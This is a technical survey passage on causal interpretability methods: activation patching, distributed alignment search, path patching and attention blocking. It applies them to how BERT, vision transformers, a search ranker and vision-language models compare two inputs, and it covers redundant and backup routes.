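Patching shows what an ordinary run has already stored at an input's positions, whereas blocking attention shows what a model can still do without some of the exchange between its inputs. To patch, the experimenter runs the model on the pair (A, B) with every attention link open and replaces A's hidden states after one layer with states from another run, called the donor. The later layers then continue from the donor's states at A's positions and the original states everywhere else.

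### Three patches

Let $H_A^{(\ell)}(A,B)$ be the states of all of A's tokens after layer $\ell$ when the model reads (A, B). We choose A′ and B′ so that the correct answers for (A′, B) and (A, B′) both differ from the correct answer for (A, B).

| Patch | New states for A's tokens | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner swap | $H_A^{(\ell)}(A,B')$ | A's stream carries information about its partner that later layers use | It carries none that matters, or later layers restore it by reading B |
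| Content swap | $H_A^{(\ell)}(A',B)$ | Later layers still take something they need from A's positions | What the answer needs has already left A's positions |
| Separate-run splice | $H_A^{(\ell)}(A)$, with A processed alone | A's stream needed something that B's presence gave it | Later layers can work with A encoded alone |

The partner swap is the test for use described earlier, except that the earlier test patched B's stream instead of A's. The splice is closer to blocking, and it is identical to a complete prefix block through layer $\ell$ if the experimenter splices in both inputs' separately computed states at once, keeps their position indices and assigns every special token to one of the inputs.

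Partner swaps also help to interpret a splice. If the splice changes the answer but the partner swap doesn't, A's stream needed some other input to be present, perhaps just as a token to receive spare attention, but it carried nothing about this particular B that affected the answer.

The made-up six-layer model from earlier shows how the first two patches work. In that model, B's tokens compare the two pictures in layer 4, and the reader token takes the result from those tokens in layer 6. Both pictures show a star, so the unpatched answer is "same".

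| Patch | Donor pair (A, B) | Answer if patched after layers 1–3 | Answer if patched after layers 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner swap on A's stream | star, circle | same | same |
| Partner swap on B's stream | circle, star | same | different |
| Content swap on A's stream | circle, star | different | same |
| Content swap on B's stream | circle, circle | different | same |

The partner swap on A's stream never changes the answer, because A's tokens don't use anything from B in this model. An experimenter who patched only A would miss the comparison. The partner swap on B's stream starts changing the answer after layer 4, and the content swap on A's stream stops changing it at the same point. Together, these results show that information moves from A to B in layer 4.

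The last row uses a donor whose pictures both differ from the target's. With the simpler donor (star, circle), the answer would be "different" in both columns, at first because B's positions hold a circle and later because they hold the verdict "different". With a donor whose own answer is "same", the answer changes from "different" to "same" once B's positions hold the verdict, so we can distinguish the verdict from the picture's content.

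A partner swap can also detect a comparison that a prefix block misses. In the earlier example, a model compares its inputs in layer 2 but has a backup head in layer 8. If that head works only when the layer 2 result is missing, a partner swap on B's stream after layer 4 doesn't activate it, because the swap replaces the right result with a wrong one instead of removing it. The answer then changes.

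### Premise and hypothesis in BERT

Some of the earliest patching experiments on pairs of texts used natural language inference, where a model judges whether a premise makes a hypothesis true. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, if "the picture contains no trees" is true, so is "the picture contains no elms". A model could solve such cases by identifying how the two words are related and reversing that relation when the sentences are negated.

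Researchers looked for where a fine-tuned BERT represents the relation between the changed word in the hypothesis and its counterpart in the premise. They swapped single hidden states between examples, about 7 million times at the most promising location, layer 3 above the changed word. The swaps changed the answers as the algorithm predicted, but only within certain subsets of the 2,678 examples. The largest subset had 98 examples, a size that would almost never arise by chance but is less than 4% of the data.

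In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used longer sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread", with optional adjectives, adverbs and negations. They looked for where BERT represents the relation between the object phrases of the premise and the hypothesis. For each candidate location, they tried a million swaps, then searched for the largest set of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer. The best location was in the fourth layer, at the adjective position in the premise's object phrase.

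On those examples, then, a premise token carries a relation to the hypothesis by the fourth of 12 layers, and later layers use it. Probes could decode the relation from nearly every location, but swaps worked in only a few. The swaps worked best at the fourth layer, but the comparison may begin at another layer.

The model's training may also have encouraged this early comparison. Geiger and colleagues trained it on labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, whereas ordinary inference models aren't trained on labelled phrase pairs. Without the phrases, the model's test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%.

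### Same or different in vision transformers

Lepori and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for encoding first and comparing later, testing vision transformers on two tasks. The discrimination task is the same-different judgment described earlier, with 16 possible shapes and 16 possible colours, and the answer is "same" only if both properties match. In relational match-to-sample (RMTS), the image contains two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A model therefore has to judge each pair and then compare the judgments.

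In the discrimination task, the 12-layer CLIP model's attention shifted from within each object to between the objects around layer 6. On RMTS, attention within a pair of objects peaked at layer 5 and attention between the pairs peaked later, as expected from the task. In the later layers of both models, most of the objects' attention went to background patches, which the models may use as storage.

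Lepori and colleagues based their account on attention patterns and patching. They did not block attention between the objects, so the latest sufficient start for these models is unknown.

#### Swapping a colour

To patch only an object's colour or only its shape, they used distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. It learns a rotation $R$ of the hidden state and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, and replaces only the dimensions that the mask selects:

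$$h'=R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{target}}+m\odot R\,h_{\text{donor}}\big].$$

Training adjusts $R$ and $m$ until the swap changes the answer as intended, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers trained a separate swap for each property in each layer.

Suppose the target image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the answer is "different". The donor image also has the answer "different" but contains a brown object. Copying "brown" into the orange cross should change the model's answer to "same", whereas copying the donor's answer would leave it as "different". As a control, the researchers took the state from the wrong object in the donor image, and the swap then did no better than chance.

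Swapping shape or colour worked in the early layers, but success rates for both fell to chance or below from layer 5 onwards. The reasoning behind the content swap implies that the information the model uses about an object has left that object's positions by then. However, in the discrimination task, attention between the objects does not peak until layer 6.

One explanation is that the important exchange happens before the peak, since attention between the objects rises steadily through the earlier layers. Another is that later layers still use the colour but encode it in a form that this kind of swap can't isolate. A prefix block on attention between the objects in layers 0 to 4 would help decide between these explanations. If it lowered accuracy and a control block didn't, that would mean the early exchange matters, even though most attention at that depth stays within each object.

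The researchers also replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with vectors that the model had never seen. If the comparison worked on any content, the model should classify two identical new vectors as "same" and two different ones as "different". The replacement worked best in layers 2 and 3 with sums of two real vectors. It worked less well with averages of two real vectors and not at all with random vectors. This suggests that the comparison depends on vectors that resemble real colours and shapes, although the model hasn't simply memorised pairs of objects.

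#### A readable "same" that no longer matters

In RMTS, an experimenter can also directly change the model's intermediate judgment of whether the objects in a pair match. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from each pair's tokens whether its two objects matched. In the CLIP model, the probe's accuracy reached its maximum around layer 5 and stayed there. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the model treat the pair's objects as different, but the effect quickly disappeared when they added it at deeper layers. Adding a direction that agreed with the model's existing judgment of the pair made little difference.

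The pair's tokens thus still encode the result of the comparison after the model has stopped using it from those positions. A probe alone would suggest that this result matters from layer 5 to the end, but the intervention shows that its influence at these positions is brief. The same experiment worked in a model pretrained with DINOv2 but much less well in three others.

#### Models without clear stages

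The table shows test accuracy in percent for models with different pretraining. DINOv2 is a successor to DINO. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Encoding before comparison? | Discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | Clearly | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | Less cleanly | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | Loosely | 97.5 | 89.3 |
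| DINO | 1.28 | No | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| Masked autoencoder | 1.28 | No | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| None | – | No | 80.5 | 50.1 |

Lepori and colleagues suggest that the stages come from the amount of pretraining data. The table is consistent with that, though the models also differ in their pretraining objectives. The masked autoencoder mixes the two kinds of attention throughout and still beats the ImageNet model on RMTS, so high accuracy doesn't require the stages. The stages also don't guarantee that a model will do well on new kinds of image. The CLIP and DINOv2 models both showed the two stages on photorealistic pictures of objects on a table, but CLIP scored 93.9%, while DINOv2 scored 48.0%, no better than guessing.

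The researchers also tried to induce the stages in models without pretraining, which they trained on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. They used two extra training objectives. One rewarded the model for storing shape and colour in separate dimensions at layer 3. The other rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7 and, for RMTS, between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

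| Extra objective | Discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 50.1 |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| Attention in stages | 93.9 | 50.1 |
| Both | – | 94.1 |

The ablations only partly support the idea that models do better when they encode the objects before comparing them. In those runs, models trained with the full set of objectives reached 91.4% on RMTS. Dropping the objective for representing shape and colour separately lowered this to 50.1%, and dropping the reward for attention between the objects of a pair lowered it to 49.9%. Dropping the reward for attention within objects lowered it only to 87.7%. The models therefore needed training objectives for both representing and comparing the objects, but rewarding early attention within each object helped only a little. The objectives encouraged certain attention patterns without blocking others, so these runs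 didn't test whether early exchange between the objects does harm.

### Following a match through a search ranker

Replacing a whole stream shows that information is present but not which heads put it there or which heads read it. Path patching narrows the intervention to a single connection. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, used it on the 12-layer MiniLM ranker. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. The researchers take a document such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and make a second version that repeats the query word "Quebec" at the end. To test whether one component (the sender) passes the extra match to another (the receiver), they make four runs:

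1. Run the original document and record all activations.
2. Run the changed document and record all activations.
3. Run the original again with the sender's output from the changed document. Hold every other component at its original value and record what the receiver now computes.
4. Run the original once more, insert only the receiver's new activation, and measure the change in the relevance score.

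They started with the score itself as the receiver and worked backwards, which revealed three groups of heads (layers count from zero):

| Heads | Layers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 matching heads | 0 to 8 | Query tokens attend to identical or similar words in the document |
| 2 gathering heads | 8 and 9 | Query tokens attend to the query's rarer words and share their match information |
| 4 scoring heads | 10 | [CLS] reads the result from the query tokens |

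Nearly the same heads mattered when the added word was only related, such as "Toronto". Replacing the output of all 13 matching heads with its average lowered the mean score of documents with a repeated query word from 5.1 to −4.4. This shows that the ranker depends on the group, but not that it depends on the head in layer 0.

Lu and colleagues traced three of the matching heads, in layers 2, 4 and 7, one step further back. Most of the signal reached them directly from the input vectors. Earlier layers contributed very little, so even the layer 7 head could detect the added word largely without them. This is strong evidence that the ranker can start matching words without first encoding both texts.

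The account also explains why blocking what [CLS] reads does little harm before the last few layers, since the match information stays in the query's tokens until then. It may be incomplete, because the test documents differ by a single added word and so can't reveal matches that depend on context, and because the researchers didn't trace the MLPs. They built a formula from the matching heads' attention and the rarity of each query word. Its scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the ranker's, but it ranked documents worse than plain BM25, with a median nDCG@10 of 0.43 against 0.50.

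### Matching positions and mixed states

Replacing A's whole stream requires only that A′ has as many tokens as A. Replacing a single token's state also requires the two tokens to play the same role. Geiger and colleagues padded every sentence with empty tokens so that, for example, the object's adjective always had the same position. Lepori and colleagues made each object fill whole image patches. When an object filled four patches, they shuffled the donor's patches while training the swap, so that the swap could succeed only if each patch carried information about the whole object. Lu and colleagues added the extra word at the end of the document, which left [CLS] and the query in place, but ordinary search results rarely align this well.

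Deeper patches also create stranger mixtures of activations. Patching A's input vectors before layer 1 just gives the model the ordinary pair (A′, B). After layer 8, B's stream may already reflect A while A's positions hold A′, a combination that no real pair produces. The model's answer may then result from this unusual combination rather than from anything the model stored. A patch is more convincing if it produces a specific answer that the experimenter predicted, but when the only possible answers are "same" and "different", a disrupted model will often give the predicted one by chance.

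Scaling up a patch makes this worse. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Lepori and colleagues added their "same" and "different" directions without rescaling them.

### Can a learned swap create its own effect?

When training chooses which part of a state to swap, success may come from a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network copies its input $x$ to the output:

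$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x .$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output, because the output does not depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always zero. We patch along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$. The two states differ along this direction because $h_1$ differs, and the patch spreads that difference over $h_1$ and $h_2$, which activates the normally silent $h_2$. The state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$. This exactly matches the output of the $x=5$ run, even though the patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged.

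They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on a name-completion task. The prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and ends just before naming the person John gave something to, so the right next word is "Mary". They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. In the MLP of layer 8, patching along a learned direction for the order of the names removed 46.7% of the preference. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it instead. After the researchers took out the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, patching along it removed 13.5%.

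If patching part of a state changes the output but patching the whole state does not, the result may be misleading. This happened at the first number's position in the number-comparison model discussed earlier, but in GPT-2's residual stream, patching either the whole state or the learned direction reversed the preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that residual-stream patches are less prone to this problem, which is why Lepori and colleagues patched there. Swapping an object's whole state at each layer would further test their results.

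Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they see such directions as part of how a network really distributes information. They also argue that $h_3$ itself would fail the check of removing the ineffective part, because in the three-unit network the remaining vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave that vector shorter than unit length, and patching along a direction requires a unit vector. When the vector is rescaled, it gives 5. The remainder of the suspicious direction also gives 5, so the check can't be used to distinguish the two directions in a network this small.

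The dispute over GPT-2 is about what counts as success. The learned MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues call this a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so a component that removes half the model's preference for one name over the other matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

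Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often learned swaps take such routes by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off shows which patches relied on them. On a pronoun task, when the pathways drove some units outside their normal range, 81–100% of the newly trained swaps' successes came mostly from the pathways. Patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than the others, so a patch's closeness to natural states doesn't show that it avoided the pathways.

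In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of swap on one task, but Liu and Chen had designed that swap to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary linear swaps, but the check can miss a pathway in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

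Swaps are less trustworthy when they use more flexible maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear rotation with powerful non-linear maps and reached 100% success on the name-completion task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also revisited a task that, like RMTS, involves judging whether two pairs show the same relation. Swaps with linear maps had worked better in the first layer than in later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

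This matters for timing because Lepori and colleagues rely on a fall in success from one layer to the next. Their result supports the claim that, from layer 5 on, the model no longer takes an object's colour from a linear part of that object's state. It doesn't rule out that a more flexible swap would still work in those layers. If one did, the experimenter would have to show that the same swap fails in a network with random weights.

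## Redundant and indirect routes between the inputs

If blocking attention between the inputs does not hurt performance, a researcher can conclude that comparison had not begun only by assuming that nothing made up for the blocked exchange. This assumption can fail in four ways. The model may have parallel routes, such as attention from B to A in two different layers, so that blocking one leaves the other available. Other tokens may relay the information between the inputs. The token that reads both inputs may compare them itself. Finally, a backup route may contribute little until the experimenter disrupts the usual one.

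### Two routes through six layers

The made-up six-layer model judges whether two pictures show the same shape with 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This time, B's tokens can get information from A in layers 2 and 5. Either layer is enough in one version of the model, but the other version needs both, perhaps because it compares outlines in layer 2 and details in layer 5.

| $n$ | Either is enough: prefix, 1 to $n$ | Suffix, $n$ to 6 | Layer $n$ only | Both are needed: prefix, 1 to $n$ | Suffix, $n$ to 6 | Layer $n$ only |
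|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 |

If either layer is enough, the prefix block first causes failure at $c=5$, so the latest sufficient start, meaning the largest cutoff that does no harm, is $c=4$. A researcher might conclude that comparison begins in layer 5, although B's tokens can already compare the pictures in layer 2. The suffix block last causes failure at $s=2$. No single-layer block causes failure, so a layer-by-layer search finds neither route. If the model needs both layers, the prefix block first causes failure at $c=2$ and the suffix block last causes failure at $s=5$. Blocking either layer alone also causes failure, so a layer-by-layer search reveals both routes.

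The order of the two failure points distinguishes the cases in other examples too. Let $c_1$ be the smallest cutoff at which the prefix block fails, and let $s_1$ be the largest starting layer at which the suffix block fails. Assume that opening more layers never hurts performance.

- The prefix block through $c_1-1$ does no harm, so exchange in layers $c_1$ to $L$ is enough. The suffix block from $s_1+1$ does no harm either, so exchange in layers 1 to $s_1$ is enough. If $s_1<c_1$, these two ranges don't overlap, and the model has at least two separate ways to do the task.
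- Closing layers 1 to $c_1$ causes a failure, and so does closing layers $s_1$ to $L$. If $c_1<s_1$, the model therefore needs some exchange in each of these two separate ranges.

If $c_1=s_1$, the curves look like those of a model with one route, but the model may have more. Suppose it can exchange information in layers 2, 4 and 5, and needs any two of them. The prefix block first fails at 4 and the suffix block last fails at 4, as in the original model, whose only route was in layer 4. Single-layer blocks distinguish the two models, because only the original fails when layer 4 alone is blocked.

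#### Mixtures of routes

Averages over a test set can hide whether a model needs both routes or can use either one. Suppose half the picture pairs depend only on layer 2 and the other half only on layer 5, so no pair needs both routes and no pair can switch to the other route when its own is blocked. The prefix curve is then 90% at $c=1$, 70% from $c=2$ to $c=4$, and 50% from $c=5$. The suffix curve is 50% up to $s=2$, 70% from $s=3$ to $s=5$, and 90% at $s=6$. With a tolerance of 2 points, the failure points are $c_1=2$ and $s_1=5$, so the model seems to need both routes. With a tolerance of 25 points, they are $c_1=5$ and $s_1=2$, so either route seems to be enough.

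A different mixture, in which either layer is enough for half the pairs and the other half need both, gives the same prefix, suffix and single-layer scores as those above. Results for individual pairs distinguish the two mixtures, because closing layer 2 and closing layer 5 harm different pairs in the first mixture and the same pairs in the second. Since a guess is right half the time, it is better to compare the model's margin between the two answers on each pair than to count correct answers.

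*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements with three logic gates. An OR gate works if any one of its inputs works, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, removing one connection from an OR gate changed the output very little. Removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two from an ADDER gate did considerably more damage than removing one. The connections in an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of redundant routes. However, the classification compares two methods of finding connections and assumes that each should return the same number. If one returns many more, some ADDER connections are misclassified.

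Their analysis also explains why blocking can miss some connections. Every block described so far is a removal. Removing one piece from a working run finds AND and ADDER connections but can miss OR connections. Restoring one piece in a damaged run finds OR and ADDER connections but can miss AND connections.

Patching one component at a time has a related problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component's measured effect includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, these interactions make some components look unimportant and others look more important than they are.

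### Relays and readers

A relay can be a single token. According to *The Narrow Gate* (2024), this happens in Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained to handle images and text together from the start. The marker at the end of the image receives most of the attention that text tokens give to the image, and its hidden state carries the most information about what the image shows. Blocking attention to the image patches but not to this marker would therefore leave the main route open. In models that add a separate image encoder to a language model, the information stays spread over many image tokens.

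The question can also relay information from an input to later tokens. When Kaduri and colleagues stopped newly generated words from attending to the image, the model still named the main objects and described some of their positions, because the question's tokens had already attended to the image. When they instead stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image but let the generated words do so, the model no longer produced meaningful descriptions.

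In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared what a model uses with what it can do without. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name an object, say where it is in the image, or say where it is relative to another object. The answer position can get the information directly from the image or through the question's tokens.

To see which route the model normally uses, they ran it on one image and, in every layer, patched in the states of the question's tokens from a run on another image with a different answer. The image and the question's tokens then pointed to different answers. Separately, they blocked each route in every layer. The table gives the share of answers that followed the patched question tokens, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, under two of the blocks.

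| Task and images | Answers that followed the question's tokens | Answer position can't read the image | Question's tokens can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position, drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation, drawn shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Naming, natural images | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Position, natural images | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |
| Relation, natural images | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |

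Blocking the direct route barely lowers accuracy on any task. The largest drop on any dataset was 9.6 points, on simple scenes with two objects. On the same dataset, blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image lowered accuracy by 41.2 points, from 94.6% to 53.4%.

The naming task is a counterexample to the premise. The patches show that the model takes the object's identity straight from the image, but blocking that route doesn't hurt performance. The information can also travel through the question's tokens. When Salazar and colleagues replaced a natural image with noise but inserted the question states from a run with the real image, the model chose the right object 81.9% of the time and answered relation questions correctly 94.9% of the time.

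A similar substitution probably happens in the relation task with drawn shapes. The model relies on the question's tokens in 98% of cases, but blocking their access to the image lowers performance by only 10.5 points. The answer position could read the image directly, or the information could pass through special tokens, which the researchers did not block. They suggest that special tokens may explain why stopping the answer position from reading the question's tokens lowered performance so little, by at most 1.6 points on average for any task. None of their experiments blocked the route through the question's tokens, the direct route and the special tokens at the same time.

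The usual route also depends on the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible objects, much more of the information used to name the object passed through the question's tokens, although accuracy stayed about the same. Rewording the question without changing the answer format did not have this effect. A route found to be unused with one prompt format may therefore be used with another.

In an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, patches and blocks disagree in the opposite direction. The patches again suggest that naming uses the direct route, but stopping the question's tokens from reading the image lowered accuracy on drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Patches detect only information that differs between the two runs. The question's tokens may need information that both images share, such as that there is one object to name, or the block may put those tokens into states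 that the model can't handle.

None of these tasks requires the model to compare its two inputs, the image and the question. They still show why, in a comparison of A and B, the tokens after both inputs need as much scrutiny as the inputs themselves. In a causal decoder, if the score stays high when B←A is fully blocked and no token between the inputs acts as a relay, the comparison must happen in these later tokens. In a bidirectional model, the experimenter can also stop A and B from reading any shared token. If the score now falls, a relay was probably passing information to one of the inputs. If it doesn't, the comparison can happen in the reader or in other tokens outside the inputs.

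*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a search for the text tokens that relay information, which blocks tokens one at a time and measures the effect on the answer. If two tokens hold the same information, blocking either one alone does not change the answer. The method first reduces the model to the smallest set of attention heads that preserves most of its behaviour, which should remove some of this redundancy. The results therefore apply to the reduced model, which may use fewer relay tokens than the full one.

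Zhang found redundancy in a real two-image comparison, matching points between two views of one scene. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 77% of the time, and a probe on the answer position reached 80%. Removing the part of the state that the probe used changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model was using other information to get the right answer, either from elsewhere in that state or from other positions in later layers. The same model also partly compensated when Zhang reset the trained attention of its cross-image heads.

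### Backups that appear after damage

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. In the name-completion task, three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed these heads and measured the margin, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight other heads, already known as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

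To check that the increase mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the outputs of the eight backups at their values from the intact run. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The backups therefore account for part of the repair, but a margin of about 1.7 remained, two thirds of the original. Freezing the eight heads selected by Gong and colleagues' method instead lowered the margin by 0.90, which still left more than half of the original. Much of what keeps the answer right must therefore lie outside these heads.

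A backup component that does nothing in the intact model can't be found by studying that model alone. Gong and colleagues prove that its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it can all be identical to those of an irrelevant component. Their method instead measures how much more damage removing a head does after the main heads have been removed. It ranks a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Evidence from other groups of heads is weaker. The method's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

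#### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair involves no switch. In their account, a later component always responds to the main one in the same way, and removing the main one makes this response visible. They vary the main component's signal by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. The later component's contribution to the margin is then roughly

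$$E(\lambda)=a+\gamma\lambda .$$

A negative $\gamma$ makes the component contribute less when the main signal is present. If $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=-0.3$, it contributes 0.2 in the normal run and 0.5 when the main signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both runs, though the increase can look as if a backup mechanism has switched on.

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the name movers and measured the ten heads in later layers that belong to the known circuit. Seven followed the formula, all as counterweights. Five of these were documented backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. A head that normally suppresses the name the model is about to give had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Some of the apparent repair may therefore come from weaker suppression of the right answer rather than from other heads taking over the name movers' work.

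The evidence for a straight line is limited. The researchers fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and checked it at two doses in between. As they acknowledge, this shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, and the backups' response grew with each removal. A counterweight would produce this growth, but so could several backups with different thresholds.

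The dispute matters less for a prefix block, because a later head can keep the score up after the block whether it switches on or merely stops pushing the score down. The premise fails either way. The dispute does affect how the intact model is described, since a counterweight head was influencing the original answer and a dormant head was not.

#### A task with no compact backup

Models don't always have backup routes. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four language models continue sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or event. They found a set of connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between such sentences. When they removed that set and searched again, the best set they found restored at most 0.04%. When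 they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best remaining set restored less than 6%.

This is strong evidence against a second compact circuit of the kind Punzo and colleagues' method can find, but, as they point out, it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections. Their way of removing a connection may also fail to trigger a dormant backup. They replaced the connection's activation with one from the opposite sentence, so the later layers received a wrong signal rather than a missing one. A backup that responds only to a missing signal would stay inactive.

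None of these three studies gives the model two inputs to compare. They show that some language models can compensate for damage when processing a single text, but not how often a model does so when an experimenter blocks attention between two documents or images.

### Testing for other routes

The first remedy is to block both directions and all possible relays together. Blocking one direction at a time takes little compute but can be badly misleading, as the small losses in monoBERT showed. To check for leaks, the experimenter can swap one input, then the other. No token's state up to the cutoff should change under both swaps. This check takes two extra runs per pair and also reveals relays that nobody thought to list. However, a wider block disturbs more of the network, so the experiment needs controls that remove a similar amount of attention without separating the inputs. A joint block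 also can't show which of the blocked routes the model normally uses.

With that mask in place, the experimenter can run prefix and suffix sweeps, which block only unbroken runs of layers from the bottom or the top. The sweeps take 23 different masks for a 12-layer model and 47 for a 24-layer model, while testing every combination of layers would take 4,096 and almost 17 million. The sweeps therefore miss some combinations, as in the model that needs any two of three layers. Blocking each layer on its own catches that case. This adds 10 masks for the smaller model and 22 for the larger, because the sweeps already include the masks that block only the first or only the last layer.

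A third test freezes later components, as Gong and colleagues did. The experimenter records a later component's output in the intact run, then blocks the early exchange while holding the component at that output. Suppose the six-layer model normally compares the pictures in layer 2, and its route in layer 5 outputs nothing unless the first comparison is missing. Blocking layer 2 alone leaves accuracy at 90%. Freezing the layer 5 route as well, so that it still outputs nothing, lowers accuracy to 50%, which shows that this route was acting as a backup.

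But if layer 5 always supplies its own copy of the comparison result, freezing it preserves that result and accuracy stays at 90%. The test can therefore miss parallel routes that blocking both layers together would expose. Freezing the reader would be even worse, since its recorded state may already contain the answer. The components to freeze are the later attention heads that could carry information from one input to the other.

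Freezing requires an intact run for every example and enough memory to store the outputs. Finding the right heads takes more computation. Gong and colleagues' search takes about two evaluations for each candidate head, or 284 for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. Freezing the scale factors in the normalisation steps also helps, because removing one component can amplify the others without any head taking over its role. When Gong and colleagues froze these factors, the known backups kept about 80% of their increase.

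The last remedy is to block all exchange between the inputs and then reopen one route. In the six-layer model, reopening layer 2 or layer 5 alone restores 90% if either is enough, but the experimenter has to reopen them together if the model needs both. Trying every pair of layers takes 66 runs in a 12-layer model and 276 in a 24-layer one. The reopened route can also be narrower than a whole layer, such as the small set of shared tokens that restored most of VGGT's lost accuracy.

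A successful restoration shows that a route is sufficient when all the others are blocked, but the intact model may not use it. In Salazar and colleagues' naming task, the question's tokens could supply the answer when the image was noise, but the model almost never used them when the image was intact.
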